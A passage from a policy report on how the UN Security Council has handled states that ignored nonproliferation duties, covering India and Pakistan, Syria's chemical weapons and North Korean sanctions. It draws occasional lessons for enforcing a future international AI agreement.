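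Some practical work has continued. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact. In 2025 the committee approved its first voluntary technical guide, on export controls, fourteen years after the Council asked it to consider producing one. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export-control laws. Paragraph 3 has also required the other five to have such controls for more than two decades, and sensitive goods could pass through some of them.

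### Why a law on paper proves little

The matrices record what governments say they have done, because the experts compile them mainly from national reports, supplemented by other official information. The WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* notes that the matrices are meant to help states carry out the resolution, not to measure compliance. Neither the resolution nor the committee prescribes a list of goods to control, so two states can both report an export-control law while controlling different goods.

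The phrase "appropriate and effective laws" makes compliance even harder to judge. Switzerland complained during the 2004 debate that it was imprecise, and the Stimson Center reports that governments still differ over what counts as appropriate. Exchanging model laws has narrowed the differences somewhat.

Even a well-drafted law may not catch a smuggler. South Africa's delegate said in 2004 that nobody would apply for a licence to export to a known terrorist group. The buyer would use a front company, and an official could refuse the sale only with intelligence about where the goods were really going. Pakistan illustrated the problem when its delegate told the Council, less than three months after Khan's confession, that the country already met most of the resolution's requirements and had laws requiring express procedures to control nuclear materials and missile technology.

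Enforcement also depends on officials who know their job. A survey cited by the Stimson Center went to the contact points of 105 states and received only 34 replies, many from people who found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role. According to UNODA, officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 stressed that licensing procedures and control lists alone no longer showed whether a system worked. Better evidence would include refused licences, seized shipments and prosecutions, and an estimate of what the authorities had missed.

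### What happens to a state that does not comply

The resolution sets no penalty. As the British and German delegates said in 2004, enforcement would need a further Council decision, which any permanent member could veto. The committee cannot impose sanctions. It decides unanimously, as France explained at the time, so an elected member can block it despite having no veto in the Council.

The experts have little independence. They have no agreed mandate to approach a government without being asked, unlike the experts who monitor sanctions on particular countries. The United States complained in 2022 that no other subsidiary body of the Council worked under "such self-defeating constraints". Russia wants the committee to keep strict control of the experts, and in March 2024 it warned against giving the committee oversight functions that could become a pretext for interference. In November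 2025, according to Security Council Report, the United States said that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

A state that falls short can therefore expect advice, training and offers of help. The committee has reached out to the eight states that have never reported. This approach suits a small country with few customs officers, since sanctions would not supply the staff it lacks. However, it gives the Council no leverage over a government that has the staff and money to comply but chooses not to.

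## States that had never joined: India and Pakistan in 1998, Syria in 2013

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, left India, Pakistan and Israel free to keep their own weapons. The Council had gone further in 1998, when it responded to nuclear tests in South Asia by asking India and Pakistan to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT. Both refused, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters opened civilian trade to India anyway. In September 2013 the Council ordered Syria, which had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention since it opened for signature in 1993, to give up its chemical arsenal. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, but it hid part of its programme and continued to use chemical weapons.

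### What the Council asked of India and Pakistan

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own on 28 and 30 May. Neither had joined the NPT or signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which has never entered into force, so the tests broke no treaty. The foreign ministers of the five permanent members agreed on a response in Geneva on 4 June. Two days later the Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 1172. Four elected members, Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden, sponsored the draft.

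According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), the Council demanded that India and Pakistan carry out no more nuclear tests. It called upon them to stop developing nuclear weapons immediately, not to deploy any, and to stop producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. It also called upon them to stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. The Council urged both to join the NPT and the CTBT "without delay and without conditions". Joining the NPT would have meant disarming, because the treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers.

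Almost none of the resolution is worded as an order. It does not mention Chapter VII or Article 25, and it uses the word "decides" only to keep the matter on the Council's agenda. The Council expressed grave concern about peace and stability in South Asia, but it did not determine that the tests threatened the peace. Under the Namibia test, only the demand to stop testing can seriously be argued to be binding. The debate offers little support for that argument, since the delegate of Sweden, which sponsored the resolution, described it as a message.

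The resolution also set no penalty. In it, the Council encouraged other states to block exports that could help the two weapons programmes, and said it was ready to consider further how to ensure the resolution was carried out. Russia's delegate, Sergey Lavrov, noted that the text contained no sanctions and described the sanctions already imposed by some governments as unjustified. A draft with sanctions would therefore have risked a Russian veto.

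After the vote, Pakistan's delegate called the Council's action "devoid of realism as well as legality and morality". He said non-proliferation was outside the Council's competence and accused the five nuclear powers of seeking legitimacy for their own arsenals. Some members that voted for the text shared part of this complaint. Gambia said that having different rules for different states could not be justified. Costa Rica conceded that the Council had not protested against earlier tests, "for reasons of global balance". The five permanent members had carried out some two thousand tests by then. The United States and China would face the same charge if they condemned another country's first AI project to exceed a limit that their own laboratories had already passed.

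### The request to Israel

Egypt and the United Arab Emirates complained in the same debate about Israel, which was also outside the NPT. The Council had already addressed Israel's nuclear sites in 1981, after Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor under construction near Baghdad, on 7 June. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

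On 19 June 1981 the Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel urgently to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The United States voted in favour after negotiating a text without sanctions. Israel never complied, and the Council has not penalised it for refusing.

### From condemnation to a waiver

The foreign ministers of the G8 (the G7 countries and Russia) supported Resolution 1172 in a communiqué of 12 June 1998, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998). The United States cut off aid and credit under its own laws, and Japan and Australia suspended aid. But the United States began easing its sanctions within months. In September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban, it lifted most of the remaining sanctions on both countries.

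Neither country has joined the NPT or the CTBT, and independent estimates now put each country's arsenal at around 170 warheads or more. But neither has tested since May 1998, so both have met the resolution's firmest demand. The Council may not deserve much credit for that, because India had announced a moratorium before the vote and a new round of tests would have brought back the national sanctions.

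The larger reversal came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. In 1992 its members had agreed that, apart from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, they would supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear sites. In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade between their countries. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and keep its moratorium on testing. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members exempted India from the rule. The group works by consensus and all five permanent members belong to it, so any of them could have blocked the waiver.

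The waiver did not violate Resolution 1172, because the Council had only encouraged states to block exports. Supporters said that fuel for inspected civilian reactors would not help India's weapons programme. Critics replied that India could now save its scarce domestic uranium for bombs. A year later, in Resolution 1887, the Council repeated its call to join the NPT and specified "as non-nuclear-weapon States", according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. By then India had kept all its warheads and still obtained the trade that the NPT offers its members. A government outside an AI agreement might conclude that it can wait for better terms if it is valuable enough as an ally or a market.

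### How Syria came to join

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. They killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). President Barack Obama threatened to strike the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad. It was unclear whether he would follow through, because Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part and Obama then sought approval from a reluctant Congress. On 9 September Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed that Syria put its chemical weapons under international control, and Syria accepted.

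In Geneva on 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical arsenal. Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 19 September it gave an inventory of its weapons and sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, adopted a destruction plan on 27 September, and the Security Council endorsed it that evening in Resolution 2118. The convention itself took effect for Syria only on 14 October.

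An American threat and a Russian offer had already brought Syria into the treaty by the time the Council voted to make the resulting bargain binding. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* likewise attributes Syria's decision to pressure from both powers and a wish to avoid airstrikes. The American threat was hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which generally forbids states to threaten force without the Council's authorisation, and the Council had given none.

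### Binding Syria without invoking Chapter VII

All fifteen Council members sponsored the resolution, but the two governments that had negotiated it described its legal basis differently. Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, said it "does not fall under Chapter VII", according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said the United States had wanted a legally binding resolution and obtained one.

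These statements are compatible, because under the Namibia opinion a Council decision can bind without invoking Chapter VII. The text in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) leaves little doubt that the Council meant to bind Syria. The preamble cites Article 25. Paragraph 1 determines that the use of chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace, the finding Article 39 requires. The main duties begin with "Decides that the Syrian Arab Republic shall". The drafters left out only the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII". Russia had become wary of that phrase after 2011, when it accused Western governments of turning a Council mandate to protect civilians in Libya into a campaign to overthrow the government.

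Syria had already joined the convention, so the resolution mattered mainly for the obligations and powers it added. Paragraph 4 separately forbade Syria to use, make or keep chemical weapons, so Syria would still have been bound if it had left the convention, which parties may do on 90 days' notice. Paragraph 7 gave inspectors immediate access to any site and to any person they had reason to consider important. Paragraph 10 authorised other states to take possession of, transport and destroy the weapons. Shipping Syria's arsenal abroad would otherwise have been legally awkward, because the convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. The Council also ordered all states to stop their nationals from buying chemical weapons from Syria.

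The OPCW plan set the timetable, and paragraph 6 of the resolution made it binding. Syria had seven days to supply further details of its stockpile, and inspections had to start by 1 October. Syria had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November and all remaining material in the first half of 2014. Inspectors could visit undeclared sites that other member states identified.

| | Resolution 1172: India and Pakistan | Resolution 2118: Syria |
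|---|---|---|
| Finding | Grave concern about peace and stability | A threat to international peace |
| Main verbs | Demands, calls upon, urges | Decides |
| Deadline | No date | First half of 2014 |
| Inspectors | None | Access to any site |
| If the target refuses | Council ready "to consider further" | Measures under Chapter VII |

In paragraph 21, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria did not comply. This would not happen automatically, because the paragraph does not name any measures and the Council would have to pass another resolution, which Russia could veto. Kerry told the Council that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply. Lavrov stressed that nothing in the text allowed automatic coercion and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved".

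Kerry called the resolution "precedent-setting", whereas the OPCW plan attached to it says that the decision creates no precedent. Governments often add such a clause when they want to solve one problem without accepting a general rule, and the allies of a state that stays outside an AI treaty would quote this one. But the clause covers only the OPCW decision and does not limit what the Security Council may do in another case.

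### What Syria gave up and what it kept

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and the precursors used to make them. It disabled its declared production equipment by the 1 November 2013 deadline. Danish and Norwegian ships took the chemicals out through the port of Latakia, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea that summer. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest, finishing in January 2016, well after the deadline for destruction.

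This was a large result to obtain during a civil war. Kerry told the Council that the United States had originally aimed only to "degrade and deter" Syria's chemical capability, and air strikes on storage sites could have released the agents. But the 1,300 tonnes cover only what Syria declared, and the OPCW has never been able to confirm that the declaration was complete.

Chemical attacks resumed in 2014, mostly with chlorine. Syria could legally keep chlorine because it has many civilian uses, although the convention forbids using it as a weapon. A limit on AI hardware would have a similar weakness, since the same chips can be used for both permitted and forbidden projects. The Syrian air force also dropped sarin, which Syria had supposedly given up, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

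### Five vetoes in 2017

The Council responded to the first attacks with some unity. Resolution 2209, adopted in March 2015, condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and repeated the Council's threat of Chapter VII measures. That August the Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. By late 2016 the team had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard gas.

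These findings were the kind of proof Lavrov had insisted on in 2013. On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States put forward a draft imposing sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations linked to chemical weapons. It won the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. On 12 April Russia vetoed another draft, which condemned the attack on Khan Shaykhun and demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators.

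On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more extensions on 16 and 17 November, the second of which would have lasted only thirty days, and the team closed. The Council never imposed the measures it had threatened in paragraph 21.

Other governments acted outside the Council. The United States launched air strikes after Khan Shaykhun and again in April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave its staff the power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. Russia opposed both steps but could not block them, because no OPCW member has a veto. The OPCW's members could at least investigate and penalise Syria when the Council could not, but only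 because Syria had joined the convention.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but the OPCW received information pointing to more than 100 others, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

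In May 2026 inspectors and Syrian teams visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and the northern coastal region. Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered* reported that the Syrian teams had located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the bombs matched those Syrian forces had used at Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta. Flatoff reports that by June Syria's new government had arranged 32 visits for inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

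That month Syria amended its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council this in September, adding that the OPCW's Executive Council had restored Syria's rights in July (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). On 26 November, Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

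Even a cooperative Syrian government has not been able to settle the OPCW's questions about the country's original declaration. In June 2025, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised remained open, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Several Council members gave the same figure in September 2026 and cited the OPCW's view that the open issues could involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a declaration ever to be fully accurate. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites, which destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Inspectors also had to leave Syria in March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

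At the September meeting, Russia praised the new government's cooperation but said it still doubted that the finds proved anything against the old one. It argued that armed groups had controlled much of the country during the war and that the Islamic State had also used chemical agents. Investigators confirmed that the Islamic State had used them, but this does not explain Syria's false declaration or the aerial bombs, which are of little use to a group without aircraft.

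### Why Syria gave way and India did not

The permanent members agreed in both 1998 and 2013, so their agreement alone cannot explain the different outcomes. In June 1998 they agreed on what to say to India and Pakistan. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on what Syria would do, by what date and under whose inspection, and Syria accepted before the Council met. A resolution is much more likely to succeed if it records a working deal between rival powers than if it records their shared disapproval.

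The threat of force also mattered. Syria had refused to join the convention for twenty years, then agreed to within three weeks of the Ghouta attack. Nobody threatened to attack India or Pakistan, which had just shown that they could build nuclear weapons. The timing suggests that pressure works best before a holdout has the capability, though Syria already had a large chemical arsenal when it agreed to join.

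Syria was also weak and depended on Russia, which armed it in its civil war and had already vetoed three draft resolutions on the conflict to protect it, so Assad could hardly reject a Russian proposal. India did not depend on any one protector, and Pakistan could turn to both China and the United States. Russia had reason to press Syria only while the alternative to disarmament was American strikes. By 2017 Russian forces were fighting to save the Syrian government, and further pressure would have weakened it, so Russia used its veto instead.

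The weapons may explain some of the difference. India and Pakistan each saw nuclear weapons as protection against a neighbour that also had them. Chemical weapons were worth less to Assad, who could give up most of them and still fight the war with conventional ones. A government that saw advanced AI as essential to its defence would probably resist as India did, unless it depended on imported chips and its supplier was willing to cut them off. For many countries that supplier would be the United States or China, so the pressure would depend on whether those two had reached a deal with each other. Inspectors would also have a harder search than in Syria, because a copy of a trained AI model is much easier to hide than the rockets that went undeclared there for more than twelve years.

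## North Korea: sanctions that outlasted the will to enforce them

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Over the next eleven years the Security Council unanimously adopted ten sanctions resolutions, which together banned most of the country's trade. The sanctions still bind every UN member, but the permanent members no longer agree on them. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. In 2024 Russia, by then buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations.

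### Bound by the Council after leaving the treaty

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, after IAEA inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In Resolution 825, the Council called upon it to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and said it would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of the three months remained. NPT members have never agreed on whether this was valid.

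The Council later made the answer much less important. On 14 October 2006, five days after the first nuclear test, it adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT, and decided that it must abandon its nuclear weapons and "act strictly in accordance with the obligations applicable to parties" under the treaty. North Korea had agreed to carry out such decisions, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, when it joined the UN in 1991. Its ambassador rejected the resolution and walked out of the chamber.

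North Korea therefore owes the Council much of what it would owe as a member of the NPT, whether or not it is one. Members of an AI agreement would want a similar order against a state that left. The legal objections to general duties would carry less weight against such an order because, as with North Korea, the Council would be responding to the conduct of one named state, and even Talmon accepts that the Council may disarm such a state.

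But the order came late. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the matter that April but took no action, and China opposed even a critical statement. North Korea then had more than three years to prepare its first test. In 2009, in paragraph 17 of Resolution 1887, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay". The paragraph adds that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It commits the Council to consider a withdrawal, but not to act against it.

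### From weapons parts to the whole economy

The Council usually added sanctions after a nuclear test or a long-range missile launch. The *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense pairs the resolutions with the events that prompted them, and Kim's *U.N. Sanctions Against North Korea* lists the adoption dates up to August 2017.

| Resolution | Prompted by | Main additions |
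|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile parts, luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Nearly all arms trade; finance for weapons programmes; panel of experts |
| 2087, January 2013 | Satellite launch | More names on the sanctions list |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Transfers of bulk cash; inspection of suspect cargo |
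| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2356, June 2017 | Missile launches | More names on the sanctions list |
| 2371, August 2017 | Two intercontinental missile launches | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
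| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; first cap on refined oil; no new permits for workers abroad |
| 2397, December 2017 | Intercontinental missile launch | Lower oil cap; workers to go home; ban on machinery and metals |

For the first nine years, the Council's sanctions mainly targeted what the weapons programmes bought and the leadership's luxuries, then, from 2016, the country's earnings. The reasoning, set out in the preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, is that income from coal, textiles, seafood and workers abroad contributes to the nuclear and missile programmes. That reasoning could cover almost any export, since a government can spend money from any source on weapons.

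The first limits on coal had little effect. Resolution 2270 exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", and China bought more than 22 million tonnes of North Korean coal in 2016, up from the year before. The Council then set a yearly cap in Resolution 2321 and banned the trade in Resolution 2371.

Resolution 2397 went furthest. It capped North Korea's supply of refined oil from abroad at 500,000 barrels a year, a cut of nearly 90 per cent according to a Reuters report in The Star (2017), and its supply of crude oil at 4 million barrels a year. States had to report each month how much refined oil they had supplied. The secretary of the Council's sanctions committee for North Korea would alert all UN members when the total reached 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the cap. At 95 per cent, states had to stop deliveries for the rest of the year. They also had to seize any ship in their ports that they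 had reasonable grounds to suspect of breaking the sanctions.

The text shows what the other powers got in return for their votes. The coal ban exempts Russian coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin. A last-minute change also gave governments 24 months to send North Korean workers home, up from 12 in the first draft. China and Russia employed most of those workers.

### What happened to trade

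North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 90 per cent in two years. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimated them at $2.82 billion in 2016, $1.77 billion in 2017 and $243 million in 2018. Imports fell much less, from about $3.7 billion in 2016 to $2.6 billion in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018.

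These results depended mostly on China, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade. A ban on coal or textiles worked if Chinese customs officers enforced it. For a time they largely did, because Chinese leaders were angry about the tests and worried that the United States might attack North Korea. A Council embargo on AI chips would similarly depend on the few governments whose companies make or resell the chips.

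The effect of the sanctions after 2019 is harder to judge because North Korea closed its own borders in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19. KOTRA estimates that total trade fell to about $860 million that year, far below its level under sanctions alone. By 2024 it had recovered to around $2.7 billion, still less than half the 2016 figure of about $6.5 billion. These figures exclude smuggling and theft.

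The sanctions also hurt ordinary people. The Council cited UN findings that 41 per cent of North Koreans were undernourished, and said it did not intend the sanctions to harm civilians. But a ban on metals and machinery covers parts for tractors and water pumps, so aid agencies need exemptions from the sanctions committee. The committee works by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can hold up a request. The United States had been blocking some requests. In June 2026 Russia's foreign ministry welcomed an American decision to stop, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026).

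### Oil at sea, workers abroad and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea evaded the oil cap by transferring fuel between ships at sea, often with their tracking signals switched off. In September 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the Council that the United States had tracked at least 148 tanker deliveries of this fuel since January. She estimated that they had brought in at least 800,000 barrels, or 160 per cent of the annual cap.

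The alert system should then have stopped all further deliveries, but it relied on suppliers to report what they sold, and smugglers reported nothing. In July 2018 the United States asked the sanctions committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded the cap. Russia and China asked for more evidence and blocked the request, and they did the same in 2019. A cap on the number of chips a state may import would face the same problem unless somebody other than the Council's members could certify that the state had reached it.

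Coal smuggling also continued and appears to have grown. In a report published in June 2026, the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Sanctioned ships made 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019. The group says the trade has accelerated since Russia's veto in March 2024. But comparing 2019 with 2025 cannot separate the veto's effect from changes in the five years before it, and the count includes cargo ships that may have carried something other than coal.

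South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea shipped about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, possibly with papers that listed it as Russian. The human rights group calls that figure a "bare minimum" because it equals fewer than forty shiploads. Even if the true amount were several times higher, it would be well below what China alone bought in 2016. So the ban has reduced the trade considerably but has not ended it.

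Sanctions on workers have done less. The best recent evidence is *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published on 16 September by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments formed in 2024 to replace the UN's investigators. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, although every state should have sent them home by December 2019. They earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. American officials had put the number of workers at nearly 100,000 in 2017, so if the upper estimate is right, the ban has achieved almost nothing.

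China hosts most of these workers, an estimated 20,000 to 70,000. Another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones at a factory in Tatarstan. Russia's government brings in many of the workers on student visas, according to the team. The North Korean state takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages.

Cyber theft brings in more than labour and needs no foreign government's cooperation. The UN panel's last report described 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. North Korea stole another $1.2 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion in a single attack on the exchange Bybit, according to the monitoring team's figures in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department later put the total for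 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is about 70 per cent of the country's recorded export earnings in 2016, though thieves lose some of the money when they launder it.

The Council relied mainly on bans on goods, ships and bank transfers, which were poorly suited to stopping this kind of theft. A state under an AI embargo could similarly switch from smuggling hardware to stealing trained models or renting computing power abroad under false names.

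### Six tests and a growing arsenal

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. The first yielded less than a kiloton of TNT. Most estimates of the 2017 test exceed 100 kilotons, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Over the same period, North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), published in May 2025. By the end of 2017 it had launched missiles with the range to reach the American mainland.

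North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017. The toughest sanctions date from the same months, but so does leader Kim Jong Un's decision to seek talks with the United States. In April 2018 he announced that North Korea no longer needed nuclear tests because it had finished developing its weapons. The pause may therefore be due as much to the programme's success as to the sanctions.

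Production has continued. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, put the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On 18 November he said that North Korea had built an extension to its original uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The agency has had to monitor the program from outside the country since North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009.

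### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

China and Russia had begun asking for relief well before they used their vetoes. In December 2019 they circulated a draft that would have lifted the bans on textiles, seafood and workers abroad. They argued that North Korea had stopped its nuclear and long-range missile tests and deserved something in return. The United States objected, and the draft never came to a vote.

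North Korea launched an intercontinental missile on 24 March 2022, its first since 2017. The Council had decided in Resolution 2397 that it "will take action" to restrict oil supplies further after any such launch. Like the 2013 threat against Syria, this only committed the Council to voting again, whereas the snapback procedure it designed for Iran in 2015 could work without a new vote in favour. The United States drafted a resolution to cut the cap on crude oil from 4 million barrels to 3 million and the cap on refined oil from 500,000 barrels to 375,000.

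On 26 May 2022 thirteen members voted for the draft, and China and Russia vetoed it. Neither had vetoed a resolution on North Korea's weapons before. China's delegate said that more sanctions would hurt civilians without bringing North Korea back to talks, and blamed the United States for failing to respond to North Korea's earlier restraint. Both countries had voted in 2017 for the paragraph that promised further action, but nothing obliged them to vote for any particular measure.

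The General Assembly debated the veto on 8 June, under a rule it had adopted that April requiring a debate after every veto. China and Russia had to explain themselves to the whole membership, but the Assembly could not overturn the veto. The two countries have since also blocked Council responses to individual missile launches.

The panel of experts ended next. Its eight experts included one from each of the Security Council's five permanent members, and it wrote two reports a year that named ships, companies and banks. Its findings carried weight partly because a Chinese and a Russian expert had helped produce them, but their involvement also left the panel open to pressure. In 2018 Haley accused Russia of getting the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report.

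The Council had renewed the panel's mandate every year since creating it in 2009. On 28 March 2024 a draft to renew it won thirteen votes, with China abstaining, but Russia vetoed it. The panel closed on 30 April. Russia had asked for an annual vote on the sanctions themselves, which would have allowed any permanent member to end them by vetoing their renewal. The United States and its allies refused. Russia could not repeal the sanctions alone, but it could end the panel with one veto because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year.

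Western governments said that Russia wanted to hide its own purchases of North Korean weapons. Resolution 1874, which Russia voted for, bans North Korea from exporting any weapons, and the panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying them. Their explanation is plausible because Russia had accepted fourteen years of renewals before it needed North Korean ammunition. The monitoring team's first report later found that North Korea had sent arms and troops to Russia and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.

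In 2017 Russia gained little from trade with North Korea, so it gave up little by supporting sanctions. By 2024 it was buying goods that the sanctions banned, which was a bigger change than losing interest in enforcement. A permanent member might change in the same way over AI if a sanctioned country began hosting its companies' data centres or supplying it with military systems.

### Monitoring without a UN mandate

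Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. No country outside the group can veto its work. By September 2026 it had published three reports, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cyber activity and its workers abroad.

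The team draws on its members' intelligence and on public sources. Before publishing its report on workers, it told 35 countries what it had found about them and gave them a chance to reply. It published replies that contained new information or described action against the workers. This is a reasonable check on accuracy, but outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind many of the claims. The upper estimate of the number of workers is also nearly three times the lower one.

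Its larger weakness is that all eleven members are the United States or its close partners, so its findings persuade mainly governments that already support the sanctions. Security Council Report notes that some Council members do not think the team has the authority of a body appointed by the Council, and suggests that the team could widen its membership and explain more about how it works. North Korea calls the team a "ghost group", according to *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026).

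The reports do lead to some action. In late October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But these are national measures. They can hurt a company that uses dollars or European banks, but a Chinese or Russian employer that uses neither has little to fear from them.

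### The position in late 2026

The legal structure is still in place. The UN sanctions committee amended an entry on its list as recently as 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). In August, however, the committee had no chair because the Council's members could not agree on who should lead its committees that year. The eleven governments in the monitoring team have asked the Council to restore the panel, but Russia can block this.

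Resolution 2397 still binds Russia, but Russia has given up the aim of the sanctions. In September its deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, called for revising the sanctions, which he described as open-ended and inhumane, according to Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026). A month later a Russian diplomat told the General Assembly that Russia considered the question of North Korea's nuclear disarmament closed, and blamed the United States and its allies. *俄常驻联合国副代表：由于美方过失，朝鲜半岛无核化不再现实* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the speech.

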